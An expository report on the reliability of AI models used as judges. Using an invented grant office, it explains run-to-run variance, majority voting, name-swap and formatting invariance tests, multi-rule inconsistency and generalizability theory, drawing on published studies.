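When given the same case twice, a judge that scores in whole numbers from 0 to 100 can give many slightly different answers, while one that can only grant or refuse can change its answer only by reversing it. In an invented example, two applicants average 75 and 62, and each applicant's scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points.

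| | Average score 75 | Average score 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs give exactly the same score | 6% of the time | 6% of the time |
| A run gives a score below 60 | 0.1% of the time | 31% of the time |
| Two runs give different verdicts | 0.2% of the time | 43% of the time |

Both applicants' scores are equally inconsistent when the judge is given the same case again. This barely affects the first applicant, but it makes the second applicant's outcome close to random. The office therefore can't work out how many people are affected from an exact-match rate for scores, so it must test the verdicts as well.

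*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) shows the same effect with real data. Claude Fable 5.2 tried five times to name the author of each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same name in all five runs for only 32.6% of the comments, but it was either right every time or wrong every time for 88.2%, because most of the variation was between one wrong name and another. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly stable.

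A coarse scale can also inflate a judge's apparent consistency. In Guo's study, 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. If a judge gives nearly every case the same rating, its ratings will repeat well, but the office learns little about which cases are better. An office should always compare the exact-match rate with how often the judge uses each rating, or use a chance-corrected measure.

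The fine-grained scores are also worth keeping, even though they vary. A change from 75 to 72 is harmless, and the office can see from a score of 61, but not from the word "grant", that a refusal was close. Rounding to the nearest ten would hide most small changes, but it would turn a change from 64 to 66 into a jump from 60 to 70.

A verdict that combines many criteria can be less consistent than the judgments behind it. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents work on open research problems, a submission passes only if it meets every relevant criterion, so the overall result can change when the judge marks a single criterion differently. Suppose a grant requires an applicant to meet ten criteria, and the judge marks each one as met in 98% of runs, independently of the others. The applicant then passes all ten in only about 82% of runs (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82).

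### What a majority vote can settle

The usual remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose one run gives the usual verdict with probability 0.8. Three runs all give it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two of the three do so with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority therefore matches the usual verdict 0.896 of the time, or about 90%. For any odd number of runs *n* and probability *p*, the formula is

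P(majority gives the usual verdict) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

| One run gives the usual verdict | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 65% of the time | 72% | 85% | over 99% |
| 80% of the time | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

Close cases, where the office needs voting most, take more votes to settle than cases that were already fairly stable. Yagubyan found that 11 votes were enough, on average, to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability. But that average includes the many tasks on which the judges almost never changed their verdict, so 11 votes may not settle a file that the judge grants 55% of the time.

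The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. With sampling off, all 11 runs give the same answer, so a vote among them adds nothing.

Voting also costs money. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents for each AI review of a paper. At that price, one run on each of the 10,000 grant applications would cost $580, and 11 runs would cost about $6,400. The office could save much of this by running each file three times and adding eight more runs only where the three disagree. This would miss some close cases, because three runs all agree about a quarter of the time on a file with a 55% chance of a grant.

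Even a completely stable majority vote doesn't show whether the judge's usual verdict is correct. If an applicant qualifies but the judge refuses them in 80% of runs, a single run has a 20% chance of giving the correct verdict, while a majority vote over 11 runs has only about a 1% chance. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely in every case, which helps when that verdict is correct and does harm when it is wrong.

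How much voting can help depends on how many errors come from chance. When Fable 5.2 tried to identify who wrote Reddit comments, it was right in all five runs for 25.0% of the comments and wrong in all five for 63.2%. A vote among those runs could make a difference only for the remaining 11.8%. Judges can also repeat a bias. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on the grade band of every exam paper, but both were more generous than the human grader.

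Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, averaged scores instead of counting votes. GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model, rated 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. Averaging the five ratings raised the correlation with the reference ranking from 0.40 to 0.48. But at a fixed cut-off of 6, agreement with the correct accept-or-reject labels stayed at a kappa of 0.046, barely better than chance. With a cut-off chosen to reject about the right share of papers, kappa was 0.29 after a single run, so changing the threshold improved this judge's agreement with the labels far more than four extra runs per paper did.

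## Changing details that should not matter

A judge that gives the same verdict every time it is run on the same file may still give a different one if the applicant's name is changed. An invariance test changes one detail that should not affect the decision and checks whether the verdict changes. The test needs no reference labels, because two equivalent versions of a case should get the same verdict, whatever the correct verdict is.

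### How to build the pairs

The grant office would first list the details that vary between real files but should not affect a grant. It would then take real applications, including many near the threshold, and make a second version of each with such details changed.

| Detail | How the two versions differ | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The pay slip comes before or after the letter | The letter refers to "the slip above" |
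| Length | The same facts take 150 or 400 words | The longer letter adds a fact |
| Formatting | Plain text, or headings and bullet points | A figure disappears from a table |
| Wording | The letter is a paraphrase | A date or condition becomes vague |
| Name | A name common in one group replaces one common in another | The old name stays in one document |

Each pair should differ in one detail only. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five older models estimated a salary for each version, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic", so this experiment alone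 could not separate the effect of gender from that of wording. In a second experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers kept the descriptions identical and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Where these changes had a detectable effect, they explained between about a third and three fifths of the gap.

People then need to confirm that the two versions are equivalent. Changing "I lost my job on 3 March" to "I recently lost my job" removes a date that the claim may depend on. Caseworkers who don't know which version is the original should read both and discard any pair that could deserve two different verdicts. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, two senior physicians independently reviewed 100 invented patient cases before ten models saw each case in 34 versions. They didn't need to review every version because only the description of the patient's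 background changed, but with paraphrases every pair needs a check.

Finally, the office counts how many verdicts changed and in which direction. Suppose it swaps names in 1,000 files and 60 verdicts change. If 55 changes favour one group and 5 favour the other, the groups' grant rates differ by 5 percentage points. If the split is 30 and 30, neither group gains overall, but 60 verdicts still changed. McNemar's test checks whether a split is too uneven to be chance. With *b* changes in one direction and *c* in the other, it computes

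χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

When both directions are equally likely, the result exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A split of 55 to 5 gives 40, and a split of 35 to 25 gives 1.35.

The office also has to submit an unchanged copy of each file to learn how many verdicts change by chance. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* states that if the two patient descriptions in a matched pair differ in one demographic detail and get different diagnoses, that detail caused the difference, although the pair cannot show why. This is true only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same file. If 58 of the office's 1,000 verdicts change when nothing in the file does, then 60 changes after a name swap are little evidence that the names affected the verdicts.

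Chen and colleagues found that a judge that ignores harmless edits may also ignore important ones, so the office also needs some pairs in which a relevant fact changes, such as the applicant's income.

### Order, length and formatting

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour whichever comes first. An office that scores one application at a time avoids this problem, but the order of documents in the file could still matter, as could the order in which the prompt lists "grant" and "refuse". A model may also learn from its training text that length and neat formatting often accompany good work, and then give a high score to a long letter that contains nothing useful.

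*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 such biases. Each case contains two answers to a question, one of which people had preferred. The researchers then changed the comparison to favour the worse answer. For length, formatting and tone, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one gained the attractive feature and the better one lost it. For order, they put the worse answer first. For gender and race, they added an opening such as "I am a woman" to the better answer. The table shows how often an originally correct verdict became wrong.

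| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order | Gender | Race | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 18.9% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 16.3% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% | 27.8% | 30.1% | 42.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate of the 18 judges, and Prometheus had the highest. All of these models are now old, but their results still show that the overall rate can hide a serious weakness, as with o4-mini and length. Accuracy on the original cases is also a poor guide, since two judges with accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had overall rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

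The rates also leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 changes for the worse and 291 for the better, a net loss of about 2% of all 4,504 cases, so many of its changes may have been ordinary instability. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, a difference that chance cannot explain.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the pairs, although people should do this. It rejected 35% of the gender pairs and 41% of the race pairs, even though adding "I am a woman" cannot make a correct answer wrong. Gemini probably disagreed with the human preference in many of the rejected pairs before the remark was added, so the remaining pairs are probably easier than usual. The gender and race results are also hard to interpret because a judge could reasonably mark down an answer for opening with an irrelevant remark.

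The judge's output format also matters. Möller and Ostermann (2026) report that the same model gives systematically different scores when it has to answer "true" or "false" instead of rating from 1 to 5. An office that changes the output format should therefore repeat its tests.

### Names, neighbourhoods and patients

Swapping one name for another is a cleaner test of group bias than adding a statement of identity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs and decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

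GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.1% of the total. No later model significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear gap. An office therefore can't assume that a new model has the same bias as the old one, or even a bias in the same direction.

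Names can affect individual verdicts even when the gap between groups is small. Among the models released since 2024, the one with the fewest changes still gave the two candidates different verdicts in 547 pairs, or 2.3%. Some of these changes may come from rounding rather than the names, although the researchers set the temperature to zero.

Other details can also reveal a person's group. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 real American mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and on copies that moved each applicant to a mostly White area of the same metropolitan region with a similar average income. Three of the four models refused the original versions significantly more often. Llama 3.1 had the largest gap. It refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York State, but 34.0% of the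 same applications when the area was mostly White.

Instructions to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but raised Qwen 2.5's from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling them to act as fair-lending examiners raised Llama 3.1's gap to 14.1. An office that adds such an instruction has to run the test again to measure the effect.

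These gaps may be larger than a real lender would see. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not use the prompt format each was trained on. The files also lacked credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Area incomes could differ by up to 10%, which may explain a small part of the result.

Newer and larger models are also sensitive to such details. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* made 7,050 comparisons per model between recommendations based on dental X-rays with and without a description of the patient's background.

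| What changed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 7.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Treatment plan | 9.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Stated confidence | 45.6% | 9.7% | 5.0% |

The least stable model for diagnosis was the most stable for treatment plans, so an office should test the output it will act on.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In the mortgage study, a fourth model, Mistral, refused the original and altered versions at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the original and 2.56 for the version in a White area. It cited "other" as a reason in 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the altered ones. Applicants who are told that a document is missing can supply it, but they can't respond to "other". A finance model based on Llama cited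 credit history more often for some minority areas, although the file contained no information about credit. An office that gives reasons for its refusals should therefore compare both the reasons and the verdicts across each pair.

A judge's reasons can also vary between runs on the same file. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models check 320 AI-written personnel documents against lists of yes-or-no questions, 90 times each at a temperature of zero. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But when the question was whether a performance review stayed within 200 words, the most common word count the judges gave appeared in only 19% of runs on average. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and answer "yes" both times.

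For questions about style, the most common reason appeared in 35% to 83% of runs. This variation is less worrying, because two different phrases can both show that a text is motivating, and the measure treats them as different reasons. But a text has only one word count, so most of the counts must have been wrong. The verdict was stable only because the wrong counts fell on the same side of the limit, and it could easily be wrong for a document of 199 or 201 words. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check. In the grant office, that would include adding up income and comparing dates.

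### One rule or the whole set

In November 2026, a team at Princeton University showed that a judge's verdict can depend on whether it is given one rule at a time or several together, which should make no difference when each rule applies on its own. In one of their cases, a parent asks an AI assistant whether it is safe to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. The assistant replies that it is generally safe, suggests a dose and says it would probably try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, found that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no breach of any rule when it was given the same one together with 56 others.

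Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges on 500 exchanges between users and AI assistants. They used 57 rules, simplified from the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, and ran every test five times. A judge could answer "yes" (1), "unsure" (½) or "no" (0) to the question of whether there was a breach. Breaking any rule breaks the whole set, so a consistent judge should satisfy

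verdict on the whole set = highest verdict on any single rule

The judges failed this test on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when the set had two rules and on 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

Part of that increase may be simple arithmetic. If a judge wrongly finds a breach in 1% of single-rule checks, independently each time, two checks produce at least one false alarm 2% of the time, but 57 checks do so 44% of the time. Comparing verdicts on the same rule avoids this problem and still shows a large effect. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts alone and within the set. In almost all of these cases, the judge found fewer breaches when it was given the whole set. Many of the largest differences concerned style, such as "Be warm", but some concerned safety. When given only the rule against encouraging self-harm, the model Olmo 3 found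 that one answer broke it, but when given all 57 rules, it did not.

The judges applied each rule differently when the other rules were present. The problem was not simply that they combined their findings badly, because when they had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones in the same response.

The study does not show which verdict is right, because it had no correct labels to compare the verdicts with. A judge that sees only "Be concise and conversational" may be too strict, and lawyers also read one provision of a law in light of the rest. The problem for an office is that the judge's standard can change without anyone deciding that it should.

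Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Structured prompts.** Requiring a verdict on every rule first made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Labelling each rule with its rank also helped three judges and made two worse.
- **Training.** The team rewarded the model Gemma 4 when its verdict on the whole set matched its separate verdicts on the rules. Its inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5% on new exchanges. They could equally have trained it in the other direction, so the result is a more consistent judge but not necessarily a more accurate one.
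- **Clearer rules.** One program revised the rules while another searched for cases that were still ambiguous. With the two best revisions, 17.8% and 21.4% of new cases became consistent, and 4.0% became inconsistent. Both revisions added exceptions and stated which rules took priority.

Unclear rules are common, which helps to explain why the last remedy worked. In an earlier study, *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, judges disagreed about more than half of the scenarios for 20 of 56 rules. But making a rule clearer may also change its meaning, so people have to check every revision.

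If the grant office puts all ten of its conditions in one prompt, the judge may overlook one that the applicant doesn't meet and award the grant. The office should run a sample of files this way and again with one condition per prompt, then compare both sets of results with the panel's labels. Checking one condition at a time takes ten times as many calls, but the office may need to do so for only a few conditions.

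### Limiting how far scores can move

Instead of removing a bias, an office could try to limit its effect. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee. They first make random changes that should not matter, such as reformatting an answer, and measure the judge's sensitivity *s*, the typical (root-mean-square) change in its scores. They then pull all the scores towards a central value, which makes every change smaller, and add random noise. The guarantee is

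P(change in scores > τ) ≤ δ

where τ is the largest change the office will tolerate and δ is how often it may be exceeded. The method works only if s × √(2/δ) is less than τ.

Suppose reformatting a file typically moves the grant office's score by 6 points, and the office wants changes above 10 points at most 5% of the time. Since √(2/0.05) is about 6.3, the sensitivity must be below 10/6.3, or about 1.6 points. Moving every score three quarters of the way towards 60 would cut the sensitivity to 1.5.

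Feuer and colleagues describe the noise as calibrated to the judge's sensitivity, which suggests that a more sensitive judge gets more noise. Their formula does the opposite. The most noise it allows is

σ = (τ − s√(2/δ)) / √(2(d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *d* is the number of scores. As *s* rises, σ falls. In the example, with a single score, the limit is about 0.1 points. The guarantee would also hold with no noise at all, because pulling the scores together already makes large changes rare enough.

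The guarantee covers scores, and it may not make verdicts more consistent. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an applicant scores 62, but 58 after reformatting. Pulling both scores towards 60, to 60.5 and 59.5, reduces the difference to 1 point, but the applicant still gets a grant in one version and a refusal in the other.

In tests on a chatbot benchmark with four older judges, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method does not guarantee that the scores are accurate or calibrated, and a judge that gives everyone 70 would satisfy it. The guarantee applies to the batch of cases the office tested, and it is an average over random changes, so it does not hold for each applicant. It covers an unknown bias only if the bias has an effect no larger than those the office measured. If the office estimates the sensitivity from too few changes, the true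 failure rate may be higher than δ.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

An invariance test can only cover changes that someone thought of. Twenty details with two versions each give more than a million versions of every file, too many for any office to try. Changing one detail at a time would miss a judge that marks down long letters only when the applicant has a foreign name. Applicants who learn what sways the judge may find changes that no tester considered. Even for a single detail, finding no changed verdicts in 300 pairs only rules out a rate of changed verdicts above about 1%, with 95% confidence, and 1% of the office's caseload is 100 people a year.

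Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on what the decision is for. An address should affect a grant if the rules take local rents into account, but not as a proxy for the applicant's ethnicity. A patient's sex can be evidence for one diagnosis and irrelevant to another. A longer letter may only repeat the same points, or it may explain the applicant's hardship better. No prompt or statistical test can settle these questions, because the answers depend on the purpose of the scheme and the law that governs it. The people responsible for the scheme should list the irrelevant details before they test the judge. Otherwise, they can explain away any failure by deciding that the detail was relevant after all.

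## Where the variance comes from and why a better prompt does not remove it

An applicant's score can change when the grant office reruns the judge, rewords the prompt or switches to another model. Tests that change one of these at a time don't show which causes most of the error or what the office should do to reduce it. The office can find out both with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that researchers use to measure how much a student's mark depends on who grades the paper.

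### Crossing cases with prompts, models and runs

The office first chooses several prompts and models that it considers equally acceptable. The prompts must contain the same rubric and scale, because a prompt with an extra criterion measures something else. They can differ in details such as the order of the criteria. The office then scores every case several times with each combination of prompt and model. With 100 cases, four prompts, three models and five runs, this produces 6,000 scores.

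In an invented example, one model scores three applicants with two prompts.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Applicant 2 | 66 | 52 | −14 |
| Applicant 3 | 56 | 62 | +6 |
| Average | 67.3 | 63.3 | −4 |

Prompt B is 4 points harsher on average, a difference in *severity* that the office can correct by adding 4 points to every prompt B score. But applicant 2 scored 14 points lower under prompt B than under prompt A, while applicant 3 scored 6 points higher, and no correction that treats everyone alike can undo that. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between case and prompt. At a threshold of 60, applicants 1 and 2 get grants under prompt A, and applicants 1 and 3 get them under prompt B, with or without the extra 4 points.

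Models can also differ in severity and interact with cases. To separate all these sources, the office first estimates the variance due to runs. Five scores for the same file from the same prompt and model can differ only because of the run, so the office calculates their variance and averages it over all combinations of file, prompt and model. Averaging the five scores still leaves a fifth of the run variance in the result. Subtracting that fifth from the variance of the averages leaves the variance due to cases, prompts and models, which similar subtractions then separate. Statistical software does all this in one step and gives a variance component for each source.

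The office can then predict the error of designs it has not tried. If it averages each applicant's score over *P* prompts, *M* models and *R* runs of each combination, then

relative error variance = σ²(case × prompt)/P + σ²(case × model)/M + σ²(case × prompt × model)/(P × M) + σ²(run)/(P × M × R)

reliability = σ²(case) / (σ²(case) + relative error variance)

Relative error includes only the effects that change how cases compare with each other, so it suits a contest for a few places. An office with a fixed threshold also has to account for severity, because a harsh prompt moves everyone closer to refusal. It should therefore use the *absolute* error variance, which adds σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(model)/M + σ²(prompt × model)/(P × M) to the relative error variance.

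### High agreement between runs, low reliability

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the method to simulated data. Three models score 120 written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5, using four versions of the prompt and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 scores. For any one prompt and model, the runs agree very well, with a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. Many studies would stop there. The full analysis gives these components:

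| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Real differences between cases | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Case × model | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Runs and unexplained error | 0.108 | 6.7% |
| Model severity | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Case × prompt × model | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Prompt severity | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Case × prompt | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Prompt × model | 0.009 | 0.5% |

With one prompt, one model and one run, the relative error variance is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386. Reliability is therefore 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386), or 0.74. The following table gives results for other designs, and its last column uses absolute error instead of relative error.

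| Design | Scores per case | Reliability for ranking cases | Reliability for a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 model, 1 run | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 prompt, 1 model, 5 runs | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 prompts, 1 model, 1 run | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 prompts, 2 models, 1 run | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 prompts, 3 models, 1 run | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Four scores from two prompts and two models do much better than five from one prompt and one model. Even with unlimited runs, one prompt and one model would reach only 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.278), or 0.80, because repetition removes only the run variance.

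The figures of 0.93 and 0.74 are both correct, but they measure different things. If a particular prompt and model underrate an applicant, they do so on every run, so a comparison of runs counts this mistake as a real feature of the case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a similar ceiling for benchmarks that compare AI systems. When a single judge scores the systems, adding test questions cannot remove its tendency to favour some systems over others. With six current judges in the pool, the ceiling for MT-Bench was just under 0.80.

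Whether differences between models count as error depends on what the office wants to claim. If it claims only to report its own three models' judgments, their disagreements no longer count as error, and Kishore finds that the reliability of the largest design rises from 0.93 to 0.98. But a refused applicant could fairly object that an equally good model would have awarded the grant.

Three models and four prompts are too few for precise estimates. The 95% confidence interval for model severity runs from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten prompt wordings. High reliability also does not prove validity. Kishore built a preference for long answers into all the simulated models, and the analysis counted the effect of that preference as a real difference between cases.

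### What real studies have measured

In real data, differences between models are often much larger than the average effect of wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) proposes a framework called "total evaluation error" and applies it to a safety benchmark. Three judges decided whether 141 AI responses to risky requests were safe. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and interactions between judge and response accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the judge added 12.4%, so a wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient.

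These are shares of the variance in the benchmark's *average* score, and they would be very different for a single response. Suppose runs contribute 96 to the variance of a single score and model severity contributes 4. Runs then account for 96% of the error variance. Averaging over 141 cases cuts the run variance to 0.7 but leaves the severity variance at 4, so severity now accounts for 85%. In Messing's data, too, random noise was large for individual responses but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. An office that decides individual cases therefore can't use the published shares to estimate its own error.

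*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) tested four open-weight models with nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, assigning the judge a role or translating the instructions. The models gave more than a million scores to translations, summaries and answers in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in individual scores and the strategy explained 1.2%, but the interaction between them explained 5.6%.

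The effect of translating the instructions into the language of the text, for example, depended on the judge. It raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The average change across all four judges was only about 0.05 points, so anyone looking only at that average would have concluded that translation had almost no effect. Some of Gemma's increase probably reflects its unusually low scores with the plain prompt. But on translations that people had rated, translated instructions also produced Gemma's highest agreement with the human scores and Aya's lowest.

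The percentages are small partly because most of the texts were human-written reference answers, many of which scored close to the maximum. For summaries alone, the judge explained 43.8% of the variance. The same figure appears in Messing's study, but it describes a different quantity there.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. Seven inexpensive models scored 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as how positive the managers sounded.

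| Study | What the variance describes | Judge or model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing | The average score of a safety benchmark | 43.8% | under 0.5% | 12.4% (judge × prompt), 16.7% (judge × response) |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Individual scores | 8.7% | 1.2% | 5.6% (judge × strategy) |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri | Individual scores | 33.4% | not varied | 32.2% (model × text, with other error) |

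In the last study, only 34.4% of the variance reflected agreement among the models about how the calls differed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compared three common kinds of prompt, also reports that prompts and their interaction with the model caused little variance compared with other sources. An office that wants less error may therefore gain more from adding a second model than from revising the prompt again. But it has to measure this on its own files, because each source's share of the variance depends on the task and on which prompts and models are compared.

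Many offices will still try to write a better prompt first. There are five arguments that this cannot solve the problem, each with a partial rebuttal.

### Fixing one prompt hides the alternatives

If the office always uses the same prompt, it never sees the verdicts that other prompts would have given. Its decisions then look stable, but that stability doesn't show that the office chose the right prompt.

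*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five wordings of each judging prompt. One version asked "Is the response understandable?", and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". At a temperature close to zero, identical reruns agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 over eight criteria, and the paper's overall figure was 0.24. Human raters given the same reworded instructions still agreed at 0.80. Some of the variation between wordings may be legitimate, since other people who compared them rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100.

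No wording was best on every task. The original prompts ranked third or fourth out of five for agreement with human ratings, but their correlations were within 0.02 of the best. So several prompts can score about equally well on average and still produce different verdicts for the same applicant, and the office can't use average accuracy to choose between them.

*JudgeSense* (2026) also found that rewording reduced agreement more than run-to-run noise did on all four of its tasks. By contrast, when people checked models' answers under 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), correctness changed little. This suggests that some reported prompt sensitivity comes from crude methods of marking answers, but it doesn't show that judges are insensitive to wording, because those models were answering questions rather than judging cases.

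The office can reduce the problem by combining the results of several prompts. In the three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues took the majority score of the five wordings, or the average where there was no majority. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.61 in one dataset, but only from 0.47 to 0.51 and from 0.49 to 0.52 in the others. They did not test five runs of a single prompt, so repetition may explain part of the gain. Messing averaged the results of five prompts and three judges over 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers. Agreement with the human votes rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each answer separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two answers directly.

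### Instructions add no facts about the applicant

Suppose 100 applicants submit identical files, and 70 of them qualify. The other 30 don't, because they have savings in a second bank account that the files don't mention. No prompt can separate the two groups, even one that tells the judge to think step by step or act as an experienced caseworker. The judge makes the fewest errors by granting all 100 applications, which means it is wrong about 30 of them.

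To do better, the office has to give the judge more information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges on seven benchmarks and changed only what they were given. Although the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, what a judge was given mattered more than which judge it was. When an AI system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that had no access to the user's requirements, the answers got worse. More text was not always necessary, though, since about a tenth of the source material provided almost all of the benefit.

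A prompt can still describe the scoring standard, such as how experts use the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges come closest to human raters when a rubric describes something visible in the text, and fall short when the meaning of a score depends on the raters' habits or on the other test takers. For example, an essay can be good for a learner of English without being good in general, and a judge can't determine which standard applies unless the prompt explains it.

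Adding examples to a rubric can improve a model's agreement with human raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added three scored essays and some context to a rubric, and had GPT-4o score each criterion separately. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put all the essays in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Tau rose from 0.44 to 0.55 for word choice on one essay question, but only from 0.696 to 0.698 for content on another. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the size of these gains may differ for newer models.

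If the judge can search the office's records, an instruction to check them can also lead it to a missing fact. The improvement then comes from the records, not the wording.

### Prompts can change who comes out ahead

If prompts differed only in severity, the office could choose any of them and adjust the threshold. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, provide a way to check whether this is enough. Item response theory normally separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues treat each case as a student and each version of the prompt as a question. For a choice between grant and refusal, their model becomes

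P(grant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (θ − β)))

where θ is the strength of the application, which is the same for every prompt. Each prompt has its own β, the strength an application needs for an even chance of a grant, and its own α, which measures how sharply the prompt separates strong applications from weak ones. Three invented prompts show the difference.

| Prompt | α | β | Strong application (θ = 0.5) | Weak application (θ = −0.5) |
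|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 73% chance of a grant | 27% |
| Stricter | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 12% |
| Vaguer | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 44% |

A lower threshold can correct the stricter prompt, which still separates the two applications well, but moving the threshold doesn't help with the vaguer prompt, which barely separates them. The model assumes that every prompt ranks applications in the same order, apart from noise. If a prompt leads the judge to favour a different kind of applicant, as prompt B did with applicant 3, this appears in the model only as weaker separation. Generalizability theory measures such reversals directly, as the interaction between case and prompt.

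Choi and colleagues tested seven judges after adding typos or line breaks to their prompts, or replacing words with synonyms. No judge was stable on every criterion. More detailed instructions made scores steadier under these changes, but usually did little to improve how well the judge told cases apart. For example, when Qwen3-235B rated how natural a conversation was, the measure of instability fell from 0.23 to 0.13 with detailed instructions, and to 0.06 when it also reasoned step by step. Its reliability in separating the conversations was 0.87 in all three cases.

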